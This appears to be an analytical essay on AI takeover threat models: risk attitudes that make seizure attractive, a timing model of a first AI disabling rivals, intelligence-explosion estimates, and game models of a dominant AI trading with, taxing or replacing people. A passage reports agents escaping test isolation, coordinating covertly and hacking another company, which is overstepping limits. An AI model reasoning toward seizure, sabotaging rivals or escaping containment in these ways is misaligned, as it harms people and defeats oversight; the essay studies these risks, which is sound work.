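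A simple example shows how much the AI's choice depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose a compromise guarantees the AI a share s of all resources, while an attempt to seize everything succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Let U(x) be the value the AI places on a share x, with U(0) = 0 and U(1) = 1. The compromise is worth U(s), and the attempt is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The AI therefore prefers to attempt seizure when p is greater than U(s).

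If the AI's utility is linear in resources, U(s) = s, and twice as much is always twice as good. If its utility is the square root of its resources, each addition is worth less than the one before, and a quarter of everything is half as good as the whole. An AI that is fully satisfied by its share values the compromise at 1, as much as having everything, so no gamble can be better. The table gives the chance of success above which each AI would try to seize everything.

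| Share offered for certain | Linear utility | Square-root utility | Satisfied by the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | Never |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | Never |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | Never |
| 81% | 81% | 90% | Never |

Bostrom expected that an AI would not share most people's reluctance to take such gambles. A commenter on Grace's notes adds that an AI that wanted all the resources of space might think 50-50 odds worth taking.

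An AI's caution protects people less as the AI grows stronger. People would have to offer a square-root AI with a 90% chance of success 81% of everything to satisfy it. If success were certain, it would refuse any share short of the whole, as the linear AI would, and only the satisfied AI would still hold back. Shulman's argument is therefore most reassuring about AIs of moderate strength, while Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with much stronger ones. How strong the first dangerous AI would be and whether it could win are separate questions.

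The example also leaves out the damage that fighting does. If a successful seizure destroyed half of all resources, a linear AI with an offer of 25% would need a chance of success above 50%, and a square-root AI would need about 71%. An unreliable compromise lowers the chance needed. Suppose the agreement has a 50% chance of lasting, and the AI gets nothing if it breaks down. With the same offer and no damage from fighting, the linear AI would seize if its chance of success were above 12.5%, and the square-root AI if it were above 25%. Even the AI that wants nothing beyond its share would seize if its chance were above 50%, because fighting would then be the safer way to keep that share.

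Shulman suggests two ways to reduce the risk in case nobody can make AI robustly safe. Developers could build systems that would be satisfied with few resources. People could also commit to narrowing the gap between what the AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. In the example, raising the offer to a square-root AI from 1% to 25% raises its threshold from 10% to 50%. But the commitment works only if the AI expects people to keep their word once it has given up its chance to fight.

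### Whether more is always better

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with so many preferences that at least one of them may well be open-ended, which would give the AI a use for any leftover resources. But a weak open-ended preference doesn't justify a large risk to everything else the AI wants. Suppose that 99% of an AI's possible utility comes from wants it can fully satisfy with 1% of all resources, and the remaining 1% rises in proportion to what it owns. If people offer it that 1% share, the compromise is worth 0.9901, so it should try to seize everything only if its chance of success is above 99.01%. People could live safely beside this AI for a long time, but it would become dangerous if it were ever almost sure of winning, and they couldn't predict that change from its earlier good conduct.

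An AI's goals may also be too short-term to make conquest worthwhile. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess should not spend that time gathering resources to improve their play. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so she thinks companies may have limited reason to train AIs with very long-term goals. An AI with short-term goals would have no motive to colonize other star systems, although it might still take whatever helped it in the next hour.

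Grace's more basic objection is that a system can push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. She calls such systems "pseudo-agents". Maximising utility perfectly would take too much computation for any physical system, so people and AIs are pseudo-agents at best, though some fall much further short than others. Her example of a weak pseudo-agent is a machine with a huge number of fixed responses, each specifying a movement for a particular situation. It might reliably tidy a house, but it would never look for new ways to keep the house tidy, such as taking over the neighbourhood. Businesses might well prefer systems closer to this one, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

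Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, expected AIs to move away from that end by themselves, because he thought systems able to improve themselves would tend to turn their goals into explicit utility functions and behave more like the rational agents of economic theory. Grace agrees that there is some pressure in this direction but doubts that AIs would always end up there. She describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears, but also prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences still run in a circle. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, and a system with no habit of examining itself might never attempt a repair. Her objection is strongest for AIs that do narrow, familiar work. As Grace also acknowledges,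 an owner who wants a machine to plan and carry out long projects alone has a reason to build something closer to a maximiser.

How much an AI wants might also change because of the agents around it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI might rewrite its own goals to become better at cooperating, bargaining and making promises. Other agents would have to see at least part of those goals, and how they treated the AI would influence what it came to want. An AI that could show it wanted only a modest share would be a safer partner and might get better terms. Miller and colleagues expect the same ability to help an AI make threats, too.

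Finally, Grace observes that much of the argument applies equally well to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from what is good for people, and they have far more ability than any individual. They also seek power and cause real problems, but few people expect a corporation to end humanity. One can answer that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, or that they are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace replies that the argument should then state these conditions openly and show that AI meets them. The most important difference seems to be that a corporation needs people to do its work and buy its products, so it cannot do away with them, while an AI with its own factories might be able to.

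## Whether the first powerful AI could shut out its rivals

An AI that wanted sole control would have to get it before anyone could stop it. Its rivals would include other AIs, the companies and governments able to build more of them, and states with armies. Whether it could shut them out would depend on how far ahead it was and how quickly it could turn that lead into an advantage they could not undo.

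### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In the Foom debate, Yudkowsky argued that a single AI could leave the rest of the world behind in weeks or even hours. People can improve their tools and methods but cannot redesign their own brains. If an AI could rewrite its own program, each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process. He compared it with a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each splitting atom sets off slightly fewer than one more on average, and grows by itself if the average is slightly above one. An AI project might likewise show modest results for years and then cross a threshold. Since the loop would run inside one program, he expected the gains to stay there.

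Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the economy grow far faster. He estimated that output doubled about every thousand years under farming and doubles about every fifteen years under industry, and that a comparable jump would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But he expected many firms to share in this growth. No small group had taken over the world through farming or industry, because others copied or bought the useful ideas. He also thought intelligence consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, so one team was unlikely to outdo everyone else at all of them. Yudkowsky answered that AIs of different designs would find it hard to exchange skills and knowledge, and that fairly small changes to the brain had made humans far more capable than chimpanzees.

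Eighteen years later, each side has some evidence. The leading AI systems are being built by companies with thousands of researchers, not by someone working in a basement. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside those companies. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The feedback loop that Yudkowsky described, in which AI helps to improve AI, has started to form, but in several large organisations at about the same time.

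### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think several superintelligences would be safer for people than one, treat the problem as a matter of timing. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has two AIs and four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* (TT) runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
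- *Lag time* (LT) is the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- *Attack time* (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

An attack, in this model, is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place.

Start the clock when the first AI's takeoff begins. That AI can strike at TT + AT. The second AI starts later, at LT, finishes its takeoff at LT + TT and has its defence ready at LT + TT + DT. The first AI therefore prevails if

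TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, which simplifies to AT < LT + DT.

Takeoff time cancels out if it is the same for both AIs, so whether it is a week or ten years doesn't affect whether the first can shut out the second. The second AI has to defend itself fast enough to make up for its late start, so it can lose even if defending is quicker than attacking.

Nobody knows these times, but rough beliefs about their order are enough to set a minimum probability that the first AI wins. It wins if either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, and four of the six possible orders of the three times meet at least one of these conditions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to last days. This person might give those four orders probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.01 and 0.01, which makes their probability of a unipolar outcome at least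 0.92. In the other two orders the attack takes longest, and the result depends on whether the lag and defence together take longer than the attack.

They also give two examples in which each time follows a normal distribution. In the first, the lag averages 60, the attack 6 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. The first AI's margin, LT + DT − AT, then averages 57. If the times vary independently, the margin's standard deviation is √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3. A negative margin would be more than 17 standard deviations below the average, so the first AI is practically certain to win. In the second example, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The margin averages −12, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The first AI wins only if the margin is at least 2.75 standard deviations above its average,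 which has a probability of about 0.003.

The answer is very sensitive to the lag. The table uses the attack and defence times from the second example and varies only the average lag.

| Average lag | Average margin | Chance that the first AI prevails |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −12 | 0.3% |
| 20 | −7 | 5% |
| 27 | 0 | 50% |
| 35 | 8 | 97% |
| 60 | 33 | Almost 100% |

The extreme results also depend on assuming narrow distributions. Someone who thinks disabling a rival might take anywhere from a week to ten years will get a much less extreme figure.

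In another of their examples, AT is 100, DT is 50 and LT is 51, so the first AI wins by a single unit. If scarce resources make attack and defence each take 50% longer, AT becomes 150 while LT + DT rises only to 126, and the second AI survives. Conversely, if AIs get quicker at everything but the lag stays the same, the lag has more influence on the outcome. A two-month lead might matter little when AIs need years to act but decide the contest when they need only days.

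### Assumptions that favour the attacker

Several simplifications in the basic model make a unipolar outcome more likely:

- The first AI attacks as soon as it can, whatever it stands to lose.
- It knows that it is first.
- It has only one rival to defeat.
- An unfinished defence gives no protection at all.
- The two AIs cannot bargain.
- They meet only once, so nobody retaliates later.

Other assumptions help the defender, since a finished defence never fails and keeps out every later attack.

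Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop some of these assumptions in later versions. When the first AI can choose, it compares the expected value of attacking with the value of leaving its rival alone. If it values victory at 1, no attack at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0.4, it should attack when its chance of winning is above one in six. If it values a failed attack at 0, perhaps because other AIs would cut off trade or strike back, it needs a chance above one half. If the second AI values survival far more than the resources that defence uses up, it should defend itself whenever that has any chance of working.

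An AI may also not know whether it is ahead. If it is behind and attacks a leader that is defending itself, it succeeds only if LT + AT < DT, because the lag now counts against it. As Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain, doubt about its position lowers an AI's chance of winning by attack and raises its risk of being caught without a defence. Both effects make defence more attractive. Having more rivals also makes defence more attractive, since an attacker has to divide its resources and beat all of them. An AI with an 80% chance of beating each of five rivals has only a 33% chance of beating them all, if the contests are independent. They may not be, because rivals that run similar software could share a weakness.

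In the basic model, the shape of the takeoff is irrelevant because only the timing of attack and defence counts. It seems more realistic that the chance of a successful attack depends on how capable each side is at that moment. If so, a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up helps the leader. Bostrom, who thought the shape of the takeoff mattered, described a project six months ahead of its nearest follower. It takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. By then, its follower is still three months from the crossover.

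### Offence, defence and the weapons people already have

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that defence takes longer than attack, in which case the first AI would win even without a lag. They rely on cybersecurity research. When both sides invest little, the attacker has the advantage because it needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. As investment grows, the defender may find nearly every flaw and gain the advantage.

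A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side finds any one of them with probability q, independently of the other. The probability that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is q(1 − q), so the attacker's chance of finding at least one way in is 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10. This is 61% when q is 0.1, 94% when q is 0.5, 61% when q is 0.9, and only 9% when q is 0.99. Two very capable AIs could therefore make computers safer than they were before. But the defender has to keep up with the attacker. If the attacker finds 99% of flaws and the defender finds 90%, the attacker's chance rises to 65%.

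The balance of attack and defense also differs between fields. Chan and colleagues expect threats and protections in cybersecurity to develop at similar speeds, since AI can accelerate both. In biology, AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

Breaking into a rival's computers may not take long. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An attack in the Lag-Attack-Defense sense has to achieve far more than a break-in. An AI could delete a rival's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or hide faults in the rival's training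 code, but it would also have to reach the backups and stop the people who could start again. The cybersecurity evidence is about break-ins, so it gives little support to the claim that a permanent takeover would be quicker than a defence against one.

Some of the AI's potential rivals have nuclear weapons. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal before its owners noticed and acted. States can physically disconnect command systems from outside networks, which rules out many cyberattacks. Submarines are even harder to neutralise. The security researcher Sam Winter-Levy explains in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that they can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and that seawater blocks radar almost completely,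 so searchers depend mostly on sound. A more intelligent searcher would use the available signals better, but it would still need sensors in the water, which take time to build and deploy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues the opposite in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The comparison shows that a moderate difference in technology can produce a very lopsided battle. It is less helpful for judging whether such a lead could bring permanent control, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and its government stayed in power after the defeat.

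Nuclear deterrence also has a gap, because a state can threaten retaliation only for an attack that it recognises and can blame on someone. An AI that quietly sabotaged rival AI projects, or gained influence over the people who command the weapons, might never provoke a response. IAPS points out that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give a country such as China time to notice and react, though an unexpected leap in capability might not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a conflict between an AI and humanity would be more like a conventional war, which their model does not describe well. An AI that clearly defeated every other AI would therefore still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

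### When a small lead grows

The advantage from a lead of a few months depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability four months after the leader. The leader is always about 1.26 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. If progress gradually slows, the follower's capability approaches the leader's.

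The ratio keeps widening only if the growth rate rises with capability. In a simple example, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the date when the leader's curve would reach infinity. Measured in months, the leader is then 1 + 4/(T − t) times as capable as a rival four months behind. That is 1.33 times as capable a year before T, twice as capable four months before, five times one month before and about 17 times one week before. Any real process would have to level off before reaching infinity, but a lead could become decisive before that happens.

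How far the leader pulls ahead also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so a leader four months ahead could complete one full run before its follower reached the same starting point. It would gain much more if it could improve a model without retraining it, or change the software around the model in days. The size of each improvement matters too, because many quick rounds of tiny improvements do not add up to much.

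The leading AI must turn its intelligence into control before its follower catches up. Sabotage over computer networks might take days, but winning elections or earning enough money to buy up the world's chips would normally take years, and the follower would keep improving during that time. An AI with a lead of a few months would therefore depend heavily on fast methods, which frightened rivals would also try hardest to guard against.

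A leader could conceivably win without an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which a company with better AI earns more, buys more chips and data, and uses them to build better AI. They consider it obvious that this already happens within single firms. The loop could widen a lead over years, but competitors would see it coming and could join forces against the leader, and governments could intervene.

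### How strong the feedback is

Chan and colleagues measure the strength of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion by the returns to research effort, r. Once AI did all AI research, progress would accelerate if r were above 1 and fade if r were below 1, because ideas would then get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grew. The paper cites central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. At those values, with no other obstacle, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

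In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden consider an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, with no increase in the number of chips. They put the probability at about 60% that it would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and at about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. If AI advanced at three times today's pace, a developer four months behind the leader would be behind by as much progress as AI now makes in a year. At ten times today's pace, the same four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

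To illustrate large software gains, Davidson and Houlden use AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold increase could mean. It might turn 30,000 AIs, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a human, into 30 million considerably more capable AIs thinking 120 times as fast as a human. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in its exact numbers. Its estimates of the limits of software progress come largely from interviews. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of the two accepts that a wider range would be fair, which would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more likely.

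The estimates of r leave out several obstacles. One is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the effect of this limit depends heavily on how easily research labour can replace computing power. If labour can replace it easily, a growing workforce of AIs can make up for a fixed stock of chips. If not, the chips cap the amount of useful research, however many AIs are working. A software explosion could then happen only if past progress sped up new progress so strongly that human researchers alone could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt as inconclusive.

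*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proposes a stricter condition for an intelligence explosion. In its model, the returns for efficiency and the returns for capability must each be above 1. Returns of 1.5 for efficiency and 0.8 for capability would not produce an explosion, because the lower figure determines the outcome. If the model is right, a single combined estimate of r above 1 is not enough to show that an explosion would happen.

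Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close today's partly automated research is to sustaining its own acceleration by multiplying three quantities. The first is the ratio of growth in software efficiency to growth in research effort, which is about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how strongly AI capability responds to software efficiency, about 6.5 on the scale they use. The third is how much research effort increases with one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The acceleration sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1, so each extra point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

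Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain compounds at 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the effect. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the figure would be about 4%. They would need to have been about nine times as productive to reach 15% per point over the same period.

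On these numbers, AI research was not yet accelerating by itself. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the current figure is rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. These company figures measure how much work AI does, and progress need not speed up in proportion.

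Acceleration might also be limited to some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂ and has overall efficiency A, where 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If both processes start at 1, A is one half. If AI makes the second process infinitely efficient and leaves the first alone, A rises only to 1, so the growth spurt ends after one doubling. They also think AI could advance quickly in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and lag in messier ones. Such an AI might be excellent at cyberattacks and much worse at politics or war, so judging it by its progress in research would overstate its ability to take over.

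Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect an intelligence explosion driven only by software to concentrate power in one company or country, and one that also depended on designing and manufacturing chips to spread power across many countries and industries. The first case is close to what Yudkowsky predicted in 2008, and the second is closer to Hanson's view.

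### The visible lead and the hidden one

Public comparisons suggest a close race. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis that puts open models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the best closed ones. By this measure, the leader's nearest rival is at most about four months behind, because the makers of open models are among its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect gaps to stay small if there are more projects, but an unpredictable jump in capability could open a much larger one.

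Even a four-month lead could be enough for the first powerful AI to shut out its rivals. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, an AI with that lead prevails if its attack takes less than four months plus the time its rival needs to build a defence. Sabotaging another AI project could well be that quick. Finding every nuclear submarine, or building the industry an AI would need to manage without people, would almost certainly take longer, unless the AI had first become far more capable than any present system. The small public lag is therefore good evidence against a single AI company slowly gaining sole control, but weak evidence against a quick attack on rival AIs.

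The gap between public releases may also understate the real lead. Companies use their new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. They add that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must report. If the leader releases its models six months after it starts using them, the follower waits only two months, and their releases are four months apart, then the leader is eight months ahead. The gap between releases is accurate if both wait equally long, and it overstates the lead if the follower waits longer.

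During an intelligence explosion, the leader would have good reason to delay publishing its system, since competitors could study it and use it in their own research. But if its rivals are also secretive, the leader can't know what they have. An AI eight months ahead of its known rivals might still have to consider that an unseen competitor is further ahead, and that uncertainty makes defence more attractive than attack.

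## Whether a much stronger AI would trade or take

An AI much stronger than every rival could take whatever people own. It might still choose to buy from them, because two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. The economist David Ricardo described this principle, called comparative advantage, two centuries ago. It is the usual reason for hoping that a superintelligence would find it worthwhile to trade with people.

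### A partner who is better at everything

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates the principle with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either one. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. With the energy the AI needs for one video, it could make four hamburgers, while the person could make only one. Both gain if the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person then uses 10,000 joules to get two hamburgers instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 joules to get a video instead of 20.

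But the AI would gain far more by taking the person's energy. With the 10,000 joules that went into that one video, it could have made 500 videos itself, while buying the video saved it only 10 joules. Haggling would hardly help, because the person won't sell a video for less than one hamburger, which limits the AI's savings to 15 joules per video.

The AI would gain more by taking the energy that keeps the person alive. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 8.6 million joules a day. The person would have to sell the AI about 576,000 videos a day for trade to be worth as much to it as that energy. Counting the land that grows the person's food would raise the number further.

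An AI does better by leaving resources with a person only if the person can use them to make something worth more to the AI than what it could make itself, or if taking them would lose it more than it gained. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee either condition. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), observes that comparative advantage didn't keep horses from being sent to the glue factory once cars arrived, because a horse's work was no longer always worth the price of its hay. He adds that Europeans who reached a new continent would not necessarily profit more from the inhabitants' labour than from their land.

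*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* accepts these examples but says the theory never applied to horses. Ricardo compared trading with being left alone. In his example, England and Portugal each owned themselves and could refuse a bad bargain, so any trade had to leave both at least as well off as not trading. Horses could never refuse. If England's dictator had conquered Portugal, he would still have had reason to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but how the Portuguese fared would have depended on him. Comparative advantage makes trade profitable between parties who leave each other's property alone, but it doesn't give a conqueror a reason to leave that property alone.

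### When people can punish theft or leave

The AI's reason not to steal has to come from somewhere else, and Thompson looks for it in the ways stealing could hurt the AI. In his example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He starts with a world in which governments can still punish the AI, then removes people's protections one by one.

In the first game, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people either do nothing or, at a loss to themselves, recover the zinc and punish the AI, for instance by limiting its electricity or computing power. The AI likes unpunished theft best, then trade, then punished theft. Suppose these are worth 10, 6 and −5 to it. If people lose 8 by doing nothing and 3 by punishing, they will punish theft. The AI foresees this and trades. If they would instead lose 12 by punishing, they will tolerate theft, so the AI steals.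 Thompson compares this with the way societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

The game assumes that people notice the theft. If they notice it with probability d, stealing is worth 10(1 − d) − 5d to the AI, which is more than trade is worth whenever d is below about 27%. A superintelligence might be very good at avoiding detection.

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has neighbours of equal strength. People can now move part of their zinc production into a rival's territory. The game repeats forever, and people leave for good if the AI ever steals everything. It can avoid this by skimming, which means taking little enough that they stay.

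Let S be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, s what it gets in each later period after people have left, and T what it gets each period from skimming, with S > T > s. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives the present value of one unit in the next period. Skimming forever is then worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI skims if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

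A patient AI therefore holds back, but once punishment stops working, it no longer trades at all, and people can hope at most for a milder form of theft. This is because Thompson assumes that the AI gains more by skimming or even stealing from those who remain than by buying from them.

People also need somewhere better to go. Thompson suggests that a rival AI might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If the AIs agreed not to compete for people, or if one grew much stronger than the rest, leaving would no longer help.

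### The autocrat's stake in its subjects

If one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave, it is in the position of the autocrat that takes only part of what its subjects produce. The autocrat holds back because it has an "encompassing interest" in their output, an idea Thompson takes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on predatory governments.

Suppose people produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year and will keep doing so if the AI takes 40 tonnes a year in tax. If it seizes all 100 tonnes, they lose the incentive to work and produce only 10 tonnes in every later year, which it also takes. The condition for restraint has the same form as before, so the AI taxes if δ is at least (100 − 40)/(100 − 10), or two thirds. With δ at 0.9, taxing forever is worth 400 tonnes today and seizure only 190.

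Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But even an AI that could live forever would be impatient if it might soon lose power. An AI ruler with a 40% chance each year of being overthrown, or of losing its territory to a rival, has an effective discount factor of at most 0.6, so it would seize everything. A new AI ruler that still feared human resistance might therefore be more dangerous than an established one.

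Some safety researchers have proposed training AIs to care only about the short term, so they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that did hold power would plunder. Both points can be right, since short-term goals might make a takeover less likely but its aftermath worse.

Thompson applies the autocrat's reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased the long-term yield. He also thinks the AI might gain by limiting its own powers, for instance with a fixed tax schedule, because people who trusted the limit would invest more. That works only if they have reason to believe the AI will keep to it.

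### Payment in advance

In the last game, the AI no longer has a stake in future output. It has one chance to take something from people, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. Thompson adapts the game from Peter Leeson's study of bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa.

People choose how much to produce before the AI acts. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, the AI gains more by using its time elsewhere than by stealing from them. It can then either ignore them or pay now for zinc that they will produce later. If the zinc is worth 10 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 6, it pays in advance as long as it values a later unit at 0.6 or more of a present one. People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. If the AI is less patient than this, it ignores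 them and they stay poor.

Thompson's game is ingenious, but it doesn't give the AI the option of taking its payment back after delivery, so the bargain is more fragile than it looks. It would be safer if people consumed the payment at once, as they would with food or medical treatment. The bargain also depends on people being able to refuse to work, because an AI that could force them to produce would have no need to pay in advance.

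From the four games together, Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires three conditions at once:

- People cannot impose credible sanctions.
- They have no exit.
- The AI is myopic.

If he is right, an AI that is overwhelmingly strong and indifferent to human welfare would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. But in all four games the AI wants what people produce. Someone who lives at subsistence still occupies land and uses water and sunlight, and the AI has no use for those in any of the games.

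### Whether human work stays worth having

Thompson argues in a footnote that human output would still have value because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that could make zinc more efficiently than people might leave the work to them because it has better uses for its thinking, such as interstellar engineering. This is a good reason if the AI is short of thinking capacity, but if it is short of land or energy, people are using up what it needs.

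The autocrat example changes once machines can replace people. Suppose the AI can seize the 100 tonnes and spend the equivalent of 200 tonnes on machines that produce 60 tonnes a year from the same land, after running costs. The table shows the present value of each plan in tonnes.

| Discount factor δ | Tax people forever | Seize everything and keep the people | Seize everything and install machines |
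|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 440 |

An impatient AI plunders, as in Thompson's model, but a very patient one replaces its subjects with machines, which eventually make up for the resources spent on them. Taxing people is the best plan only when δ is between about 0.67 and 0.875, and it is never the best plan if the machines require less than 100 tonnes. Thompson's third condition should therefore add that patience protects people only while they yield the AI more than it could get from the same resources without them. Once they yield less, patience gives the AI a reason to replace them. The AI might tax people for decades while the machines required too many resources, so decent treatment in those years would be poor evidence of how it would treat people later.

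Economists who study automation can help answer whether machines would become that cheap. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do each kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. He divides work into bottlenecks, which have to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary.

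In the long run, computers take part in all the bottleneck work in this economy, even though Ricardo's principle might suggest that people and machines would each specialise. If people alone did some essential task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would limit the growth of the whole economy. People can still do such work alongside the machines, but their wage then equals the value of the computing power they save. If a computer can do an hour of someone's work for $5, nobody will pay that person more than $5 for it.

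Wages in this model are positive and need not be low, but they become a tiny part of the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computing capacity might one day reach 10^54. Even at the upper estimate, eight billion brains would be less than one part in 10^26 of that capacity. Restrepo puts current capacity at about 10^21, which would match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. On these figures, an AI that took over soon would be very short of workers and would have reason to keep people productive for some time. The comparison is rough, since a program may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

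Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, because they could always set up a zone without advanced AI and carry on as they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if land or energy is also scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Even then, he notes, the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would rise, and people own the land. That ownership is a fair assumption in an economy with working courts, but not if an AI can take the land.

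In *Discussion*, their comments on Restrepo's chapter, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think the gains to workers are much less certain. Scarce materials and space could limit growth whatever AI can do, and very unequal wealth could give the owners of AI enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth. They also doubt that computers could fully replace some work, such as professional sport, whose appeal depends on human struggle. This last point matters less for an AI ruler than for a human economy, because an AI that wants only paperclips will not pay to watch people compete.

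The effect of scarce land is easier to see in a standard production function, which Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses to argue that wages could fall too low to live on:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

A competitive wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AIs count as workers, and both labour and capital grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of 1000^(−c), where c is land's fixed share of output. The wage halves if c is 0.1 and falls to a quarter if c is 0.2.

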